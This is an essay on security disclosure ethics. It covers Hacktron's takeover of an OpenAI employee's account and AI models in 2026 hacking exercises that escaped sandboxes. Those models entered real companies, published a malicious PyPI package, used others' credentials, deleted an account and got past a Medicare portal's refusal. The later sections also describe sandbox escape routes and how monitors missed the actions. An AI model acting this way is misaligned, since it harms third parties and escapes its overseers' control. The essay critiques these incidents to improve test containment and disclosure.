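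A later study of apps built with Lovable presented its evidence without naming victims. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that the German security firm Crissy Field found that 24,664 of 34,545 projects using the database service Supabase returned records without a login. Cybernews described the owner of more than 1,000 exposed passport records only as a service provider. Leaving out the names protected people from publicity, but the researchers had still read data from thousands of databases to get those figures.

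### Whether 48 days was long enough

weezerOSINT published earlier than most disclosure policies would suggest. Rapid7's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* sets publication at about 60 days after the first attempt to contact the vendor, which would have been 2 May. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability disclosure policy* gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix, or until 1 June. The HackerOne guidelines then in force let a researcher publish as a last resort after 180 days without a disclosure timeline from the company, which would have meant waiting until 30 August.

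Those periods mainly give a vendor time to prepare a fix. Lovable was not preparing one because its security team did not know there was anything to fix, so another six weeks of silence would probably have changed nothing. Publicity worked after private reports had failed, as it did after Facebook rejected Shreateh's report. That is a good reason to publish the flaw after a failed appeal, but it doesn't justify publishing details from the nonprofit's database.

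Publication also put users at risk, because anyone with a free account could try the same thing until Lovable fixed the flaw. weezerOSINT could have reduced that risk by giving Lovable a day's notice and leaving out the technical details. A vague post might still have tempted people to look, but they would have had to find the flaw themselves.

HackerOne has since made publication harder for someone in weezerOSINT's position. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, updated on 27 July 2026, require researchers to get the agreement of the company that received a report before publishing it if it was closed as a duplicate or as informative. Researchers may usually publish anyway if the company ignores formal requests for 180 days, but the company can keep the report private indefinitely by refusing. The rules also sensibly ban other people's personal data from reports and last-resort disclosures.

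The restriction makes less sense when a company has closed a report because the behaviour is intended. A company that really means to let every user read public chats should not object to someone saying so. If it does object, its security team should review the report again. HackerOne could require that review before letting a company refuse publication.

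## Hacktron and OpenAI, 2026: an employee's account taken over as proof

weezerOSINT waited 48 days after reporting Lovable's flaw before demonstrating it on a real user's project. In July 2026, a team of security researchers waited about five hours after reporting a flaw to OpenAI, then took over an employee's ChatGPT account to show how far the flaw reached. They used the account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's private code, and stopped. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem the same day and later paid their company $6,500.

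### The events of 25 July

Discourse, which makes forum software, hosts OpenAI's community forum on its own servers. Members can log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts through single sign-on. The security startup Hacktron (2026) found a flaw in a component of the forum software that gave an attacker control of the forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT accounts of its active members without any click from them. Those accounts also gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can connect Codex to GitHub, where many companies keep their code.

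Hacktron published the times in UTC. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, was seven hours behind.

| UTC | San Francisco | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | 10–11 p.m., Friday | Hacktron gains control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | 1–3 a.m., Saturday | It reports the flaw to OpenAI through Bugcrowd |
| 13:30–15:30 | 6:30–8:30 a.m. | It takes over the employee's account, proposes the code change, updates its report and stops |
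| 22:49 | 3:49 p.m. | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

Hacktron put the fix at roughly 14 hours after the first submission, so it probably filed the report at about 08:50 UTC.

Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* puts the code change before the report, while Hacktron puts it after. Hacktron's version is more credible because it gives hours and distinguishes the original report from the update. OpenAI also had a chance to correct the sequence, since it supplied a comment for Hacktron's post and had a link removed from it. Bugcrowd's records would show which order is correct.

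Hacktron was less clear about whose accounts it entered. It began its post by saying that it had compromised several employees' accounts, but described taking over only one. It also wrote that it had confirmed the route from the forum to ChatGPT accounts before filing the report, but didn't say whose account it used. This test involved no other ChatGPT user if one of Hacktron's own researchers had logged in to the forum to play the victim, but if it used another member's account, Hacktron had intruded on a stranger before telling OpenAI anything.

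### What the takeover added to the report

Before Hacktron entered the employee's account, it had already told OpenAI that someone who controlled the forum could take over members' ChatGPT accounts. The takeover proved for the first time that at least one of those members worked for OpenAI, that an employee had connected Codex to the company's private code, and that an attacker could act there.

OpenAI could have found the same answers in its own records. In *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), Erik Avakian of Info-Tech Research Group lists what a company should know about the credentials a coding agent uses, including which code it can read and whether it can propose changes. An OpenAI engineer could have checked these details for every employee who had used the forum. That would also have shown how many staff accounts were at risk, which taking over one account could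 not.

Hacktron still had reason to worry that its first report would not be enough. OpenAI had excluded the forum from its bug bounty, so a Bugcrowd reviewer might have closed the report as out of scope before understanding the flaw in OpenAI's own login system. Uzonyi's report of a stranger's health records had also gone through Bugcrowd, where a reviewer initially closed it. An unexpected change request inside OpenAI's private code made Hacktron's report harder to dismiss.

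But nobody had dismissed Hacktron's report. Shreateh and weezerOSINT had both had reports rejected before their most public demonstrations, whereas OpenAI had had less than five hours to respond, from about 2 a.m. to 6:30 a.m. on a Saturday. With a flaw this serious, a reporter could reasonably press for an answer much sooner than the two to three business days that CISA and its partners suggest, but silence at that hour was little evidence that OpenAI would ignore the report.

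It is also unclear whether the takeover sped up the fix, which OpenAI confirmed about seven hours after Hacktron stopped testing. Hacktron messaged friends at OpenAI on X during the same two hours in which it entered the account. Those messages, rather than the takeover, may have got the right engineer's attention, or OpenAI may already have been working on the report. If Hacktron had sent the messages first and waited for a reply, it would have learned whether it needed to enter the employee's account.

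Speed mattered because someone else could have found the same route before it was fixed. If other people would find it once a month on average, and the takeover brought the fix forward by 12 hours, the chance of somebody else finding it in those 12 hours would be a little under 2%. That risk is worth avoiding when the result could be access to staff email and private code. But if a message to an engineer would have brought the fix forward by the same 12 hours, the takeover did nothing extra to reduce the risk.

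### Proof by a harmless action

Hacktron said it wanted to prove its access "without allowing ourselves to learn any sensitive information". So it told the employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before accepting. The request appeared in OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects.

The request was strong evidence because it was in OpenAI's own system, so the company could see that an outsider had got in without trusting a screenshot or following a long chain of steps. It worked much like a canary, except that Hacktron planted the recognisable text inside OpenAI's system and left the company to find it. Quoting a private file would also have proved access, but Hacktron would then have known something it was not supposed to know, and OpenAI would have had to take Hacktron's word about how much more it had read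 or copied.

Hacktron's pull request was good evidence that an attacker could have read a lot of OpenAI's code, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could have changed its products. Plumb explains that GitHub lets companies require reviews and automated checks before anyone merges a change into the main code. Those controls don't limit what an account can read, and GitHub's permissions don't separate one directory of a monorepo from another.

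Hacktron's defence that it accessed no internal code also needs some qualification. A coding agent normally loads at least part of a repository before it proposes a change, so Codex presumably processed some of OpenAI's code on Hacktron's instructions. Hacktron can reasonably say only that none of its researchers looked at the code. OpenAI could check this against the record of what Codex read and displayed, but outsiders have to take Hacktron's word for it.

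Changing something to prove access has risks that reading does not. A new pull request can start automated tests, send notifications or trigger other software agents, and an outsider can't know in advance which of these will happen. A reporter who proves access this way should choose a change that is easy to reverse, label it as a security test and tell the company exactly where to find it.

Hacktron could also have taken a smaller action, such as creating an empty conversation in the employee's ChatGPT account with a canary as its title. That would have proved that the flaw reached staff accounts. It would still have been an intrusion and would not have shown a connection to private code, but it would have kept Hacktron out of the system that OpenAI's engineers use to build its products.

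### What the takeover cost

The employee had not agreed to any of this. Anyone who opened the account in a browser would probably have seen the titles of some past conversations, and titles alone can be personal. Hacktron may also have had to look at several accounts before finding one connected to OpenAI's code, which might explain why it referred to several employees in one place and a single employee in another.

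The request probably carried the employee's name as well. Colleagues who noticed an odd change early on a Saturday could have suspected the employee of making it until someone connected it to Hacktron's report. OpenAI could easily identify the employee and should have told them what had happened. Hacktron did not say whether anyone did.

OpenAI narrowed the permissions attached to forum logins and ended the affected sessions, according to India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. It would have needed to do both after the first report, even without the takeover. Because of the takeover, OpenAI also had to establish what an outsider had done inside the monorepo while its engineers were trying to repair the login system.

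OpenAI could have authorised the pull request, because it owned the code. It was less clearly entitled to let strangers into an employee's chats, even in an account used for work. An employer that wants to allow such tests should ask for volunteers or use an account with no real conversations.

### The excluded forum and the $6,500

OpenAI commented on Hacktron's post that its bug bounty "explicitly excluded" testing against the forum, and that the award recognised "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Hacktron sent its report through OpenAI's bounty programme but attacked a server outside its scope, so Tom's Hardware's earlier description of the researchers as operating under the programme was only partly right. OpenAI alone could not have authorised the attack, because a company cannot consent on behalf of an outside host.

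OpenAI's comment did not mention the employee's account. Its published rules allow testers to use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises others, and Hacktron described no such authorisation. Paying for the login flaw did not amount to approving the takeover, but OpenAI did not publicly condemn it either. The company did not respond to Plumb's request for comment. The analysts Plumb interviewed focused on the danger of giving one account so much access. One of them, Carmi Levy, called a monorepo a "monolithic target" for attackers.

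Hacktron did not need OpenAI's forum to prove the flaw in Discourse's software, because it had already gained control of its own forum, which Discourse hosted. It could have sent Discourse that evidence at once, but it used the flaw against OpenAI's forum before telling Discourse. Controlling OpenAI's forum presumably gave Hacktron access to members' email addresses and private messages, whether or not it looked at them. The delay also left Discourse's other customers exposed.

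Discourse received the report on the Saturday, replied on Sunday and had a fix ready by Monday. It also isolated the vulnerable process from the rest of its system and published instructions for people who run the software themselves. Hacktron praised Discourse's speed but did not say whether the company objected to an attack on a customer's live forum.

Hacktron's other tests of the same component were more disruptive. Over two months, it sent several companies thousands of files and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them. As far as Hacktron knew, only Shopify detected the activity. Companies therefore can't count on noticing a test that nobody reports, so a full account from the reporter is especially valuable.

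Hacktron argued that the forum was only one possible way in, because breaking into any service that used OpenAI's login would have given the same access. That is a good reason to let researchers examine the login system, but it doesn't entitle them to break into one of those services. A criminal would ignore the forum's exclusion, so OpenAI needs to learn what would happen if an outside host were compromised. It could do this by running a dummy website with the same login on its own servers and inviting testers to attack it.

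Meta, Facebook's owner, similarly puts the community forum for its Quest headsets out of scope. It will consider flaws in other companies' apps and websites if they could affect its users' data or its systems, but only if the tester found them by passively viewing data on their own device or had the other company's permission. It generally pays for these reports only if the flaws may affect more than 200,000 Facebook users. Under Meta's rules, Hacktron would have needed Discourse's permission before it started.

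The award was small for a flaw that gave access to private code. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that OpenAI raised its maximum award to $100,000 in March 2025. Hacktron received 6.5% of that, which was more than the $2,000 Uzonyi received. OpenAI did not explain how it chose the figure. It may have reduced the award because of the takeover, increased it because of the extra proof, or ignored the takeover.

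Hacktron, a security company, also stood to gain from publicity. Its post invited businesses that might have the same vulnerable component to contact it for help, and a story about reaching OpenAI's private code is better advertising than one about taking over a test account. Hacktron's stated reasons may still be sincere. OpenAI could not have removed the incentive to seek publicity by changing its rewards.

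### Safer ways to prove the same thing

The simplest alternative was to use a second account. One Hacktron researcher could have opened a ChatGPT account, logged in to the forum and connected the account's Codex to a private GitHub repository containing only a canary. A colleague could then have used the forum to take over that account and opened a pull request in the repository. This would have demonstrated every step from the forum to private code without involving an employee.

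OpenAI would still have had to check whether its staff had made the same connections. Staff accounts might also have had extra security that ordinary customer accounts lacked. These were gaps in the evidence, but Hacktron could have asked OpenAI about both directly.

This test would have protected the employee but not Discourse, because Hacktron would still have needed control of OpenAI's forum. Hacktron could have avoided that too by showing OpenAI the attack on Hacktron's own forum and asking what an attacker could do with the same control over OpenAI's. The report would then have contained a proven flaw at Discourse and a suspicion about OpenAI's login. Hacktron might reasonably have expected a reviewer to dismiss the suspicion, particularly since the forum was out of scope.

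A staff test account would have provided better evidence than a customer account. An OpenAI engineer could have created a dummy employee account, given it realistic permissions and logged it in to the forum. Hacktron could then have taken it over and opened a pull request in a repository made for the test. This would have shown whether staff security stopped the attack. OpenAI did not offer such an account in its published rules, but Hacktron could have asked for one in its first report.

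Asking for permission would have done little more than delay Hacktron by a few hours. It had already filed the report and knew people at OpenAI it could contact. It could have told them that it believed it could reach employees' accounts and private code, and asked whether OpenAI wanted a demonstration. OpenAI might well have refused, because an engineer who already believes the report doesn't need one.

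A researcher known as Ryotak handled a smaller uncertainty this way. In Meta's *From Hacking Movie to Diamond League*, Ryotak describes planning to test a Quest 2 headset, realising that it was no longer in scope and asking Meta about it. Much less was at stake, and it is easier to wait for an answer about a headset on your own desk than about a flaw in a live login system. Even so, Meta tells all its testers to ask before doing anything its terms forbid or do not address.

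Before filing, a reporter needs enough evidence to persuade someone who has heard nothing about the flaw. The case for further testing weakens after a credible report, because the company can say what it still doubts and the reporter can design a test to answer that doubt. Hacktron tested again before OpenAI had asked for anything. It deserves credit for stopping after one pull request and reporting what it had done, but it should have used a real employee's account only as a last resort.

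### Meta's $300,000 award

Meta paid far more for a flaw that also exposed employees. Its personal agent, Muse, runs on a virtual machine, a separate cloud computer that each user shares with the agent. About four months before Muse's public launch, a researcher found that outsiders could reach machines used by Meta's employees and engineers. A change to Meta's network had made some outside requests look internal, so the login check accepted them.

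The researcher accessed conversations and tokens, which let software log in to other services. Meta shut down the affected service, fixed the flaw and awarded $300,000, according to eWeek's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, which summarised Meta's disclosure of 2 November 2026. The award was 46 times Hacktron's, even though the Muse researcher had accessed employees' conversations and Hacktron had tried to avoid reading private data.

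The two companies have different price lists, and Meta had just built a product whose users would entrust it with their email and credentials, so the difference in payment doesn't show that Meta paid more because the researcher saw more. The $300,000 was also the largest award in a generous programme. By November, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions, an average of nearly $19,000 per valid finding.

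The Muse researcher probably had clearer permission too. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, wrote that security researchers had tested Muse in a private bug bounty before its launch on 8 September, when Meta opened the programme to everyone. The award came from Muse's own programme, so Meta evidently accepted the finding as eligible. But neither Sheasha nor eWeek gives the private programme's rules or start date, so it is unclear whether the researcher was allowed to enter employees' machines or only to test Muse and report any way in.

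Meta's general rules would not have allowed a tester to browse those machines freely. Researchers must use test accounts and may not interact with anyone else's real account without the owner's "explicit written consent". The rules include the example "do not test against Mark Zuckerberg's account", a warning Meta still draws from Shreateh's post on that account thirteen years earlier.

The private programme may have had different terms, and the employees may have agreed to take part, but the use of a test machine does not by itself show that they agreed. Sheasha wrote that staff had been using Muse since early 2026 and had given it access to their own inboxes and calendars, so a machine Meta regarded as a test system could have held an employee's real email or a token that gave access to it.

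eWeek reported that Meta had not disclosed how many machines were exposed, what the tokens could do or whether it had revoked them. The number of conversations the researcher opened would be just as useful. A glimpse of one would have been enough to prove the flaw, and if the researcher had two test machines, a canary on one of them could have proved it without exposing an employee.

Meta gives researchers less reason to go further than that. It says on its bounty page that it pays according to the "maximum security impact found internally", so its own engineers work out how far a flaw reaches. The same page lists $130,000 for an account takeover, 20 times what Hacktron received. If OpenAI made a similar promise, a tester who had proved a takeover between two of their own accounts could earn the full reward without entering an employee's account.

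Later research on Muse shows how much a tester can prove on a single machine. The security firm NebuSec found that a malicious web page could lead to the theft of a user's conversations, memories and login credentials, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. Because Muse keeps each user's data on a separate machine, NebuSec could show the full harm to one victim while testing in a contained environment. Its tests did not demonstrate access to any other user's machine and could not show whether such access was possible. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them.

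## Tests by AI agents that reached real organisations in 2026

NebuSec could test Muse in a contained environment. AI companies also try to contain the exercises that measure how well their models can hack. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got out of such exercises and entered real organisations' systems. Nobody at the AI companies had chosen these targets, and the companies usually took weeks or months to discover the intrusions.

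### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag". Irregular, an outside testing firm, built them. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*:

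- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the invented one, in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.
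- An internal research model entered an unrelated organisation's system and downloaded files. It stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outsider's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

In the first incident, the model clearly reached customers' data, and it counted 433 users in its notes. Anthropic did not say whether the security company's database or the files taken by the research model contained customer data.

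Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that a system was real, and recklessness, in which they risked harm to finish a narrow task. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercises.

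To test for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. The evidence was therefore visible in the results, but Anthropic had asked the copies whether each result was real, while it had told the original model that nothing was real.

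### OpenAI, Meta and Google

In July, OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym.

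The models also used other people's accounts. OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts across four other services. Its later technical report adds that agents used credentials Hugging Face users had exposed online, and that one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The statement did not mention customer data. Reuters also cited a report by The Information that the model had altered the other company's internal environment. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

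Google's Gemini used other people's credentials to enter three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's exercises. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said the model stopped in all three cases, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google said the model did no damage, but it is unclear from press accounts of the company's statement whether the model saw customer data.

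### Why permission did not carry over

Irregular could authorise Anthropic's models to attack the machines it had set up for the exercises, but neither company could authorise an attack on a third party's machine. Reaching one by mistake may lessen the blame, but the owner still had not agreed to the attack. The intrusions were also unnecessary, because the exercises could have measured the models' skills on the invented companies alone.

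Google likened its incident to a bug bounty, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bounty has invited people to test its systems under stated rules, whereas Gemini was following the rules of somebody else's exercise. Under Google's own bounty rules, testers may target only their own accounts, so guessing a stranger's password would be a violation. Gemini did stop, however, as bounty rules usually require when a tester comes across someone else's data.

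Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but reasoned that the company was part of the exercise because the exercise's network could reach it. When Anthropic replayed the incident and asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission.

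The second question was leading, so the model's answers are weak evidence of what it would have done. In a more informative experiment, the model continued to interact with the real site in about 69% of unchanged replays. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Instructions for a test should therefore state who has given permission and for which systems.

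### What a sandbox needs

Testing in a sandbox, like Hacktron's rehearsal on its own forum, means attacking something set up for the purpose. It works only if the attack can't reach anything else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for testers who use its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. The incidents show why testers need such rules and where they should go beyond them.

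The sandbox should have no live route to the internet, even an indirect one. By default, Anthropic allows a connection only to the model itself. OpenAI had blocked direct access but let its models install software through an internal service that could reach outside, and the models got out through that service. A fixed offline copy of the software would have closed this route. Designers can also give invented companies web addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register, so they can't belong to a real business.

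Designers should invent the accounts and data in an exercise, and the credentials should work nowhere else. Mythos 5 found credentials in its exercise that gave it access to the real internet. Designers could also put a canary in every invented record, so that a reviewer would know that a record without one might have come from outside the exercise.

A tester should then try to get out of the sandbox before the test begins, for example by sending a canary to an outside server they own. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet was reachable until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The tester should try from every machine in the exercise, because Anthropic's internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. A failed attempt shows only that one route is closed, so Anthropic also wants the model to look for a way out, under close supervision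 and preferably inside a second sandbox.

Watching a sample of ordinary test runs would probably miss the ones that reach real organisations. In its first review, Anthropic found six runs that entered real organisations among 141,006 in which Claude could have had internet access. If such runs occurred at random, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including one.

The test also needs a rule for stopping when signs of a real target appear, such as a connection to an address outside the exercise. Relying on the model to apply that rule is risky. When Anthropic replayed the moment when its research model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded of the permitted targets immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it was reminded three turns earlier.

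Software outside the model should therefore end the run, based on the model's actions rather than its explanations of them. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not.

The model also needs a way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command did not work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with a clear option to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Before they start, testers should check that the option to quit works and that the exercise can be solved.

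Staff must also be ready to stop a test. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious network activity by ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July after another alert, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began the next day.

Finally, the company needs logs that the agent can't alter, showing which outside systems and accounts the agent entered, when, and what it read, copied or changed. The company must also be able to find the relevant logs. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6. The company found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

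### When the test needs the internet

Some tests can't run in a sealed sandbox. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was internally testing the agent's ability to find information, and nobody had asked the agent to hack anything.

An OpenAI agent found a way around a Medicare web portal's refusal of some of its requests, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

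For a research task like this, testers could limit the agent to public pages on approved sites and end the attempt when a site refuses access. A sandbox filled with copies of public pages would be safer still, but a less realistic test of searching the internet.

### Telling the organisations affected

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion on 11 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI emailed an address that researchers use to report flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

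That address is suitable for reporting a flaw that someone might exploit, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion that its own agent had already carried out. The usual timing makes little sense for such a report, because a reporter keeps a flaw private to give the vendor time to fix it, whereas an organisation needs to know about an intrusion at once. It may have to warn its customers, look for anything the agent left behind and save its logs before they expire. If the Medicare portal kept logs for 90 days, it would have had six days left to save its records of the intrusion when OpenAI's email arrived.

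The time between discovering an intrusion and telling the victim varied widely:

| Incident | Intrusion | AI company discovered it | Victim told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one organisation it had not yet reached |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | August | After discovery, date not given |
| Google | May | Late July | Date not given |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
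| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September |

Anthropic sent its first notices within three days, including a weekend. OpenAI had good reason to keep investigating the Medicare intrusion, but it could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. It should also have contacted the government's security staff directly and made sure someone had read the message.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Australia's government also missed an intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why. An AI company therefore can't wait for a complaint. Hugging Face did notice its intrusion, and told the public and the police on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted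 Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models.

In a useful notice, the AI company would report what its logs show, anything the agent left behind and the flaw that let it in. It should also say who holds copies of the data and offer to delete them once the organisation no longer needs them as evidence. Anthropic says it notified all affected parties, but does not say whether the users whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded were told. The company that held their accounts was better placed than Anthropic to tell them, provided Anthropic's logs showed whose data the model had taken.

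Google told the three companies and federal authorities about its incident but said the incident did not warrant public disclosure. It confirmed what had happened only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Private notice may have been enough for those three companies, but publication helps to uncover other cases. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published the Hugging Face incident, and Irregular alerted Google after the same disclosure. Google could have published an account in July or August without naming the companies, as Anthropic did. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations for tests of the most advanced models. Under such obligations, the company whose model broke in would no longer decide whether to disclose.
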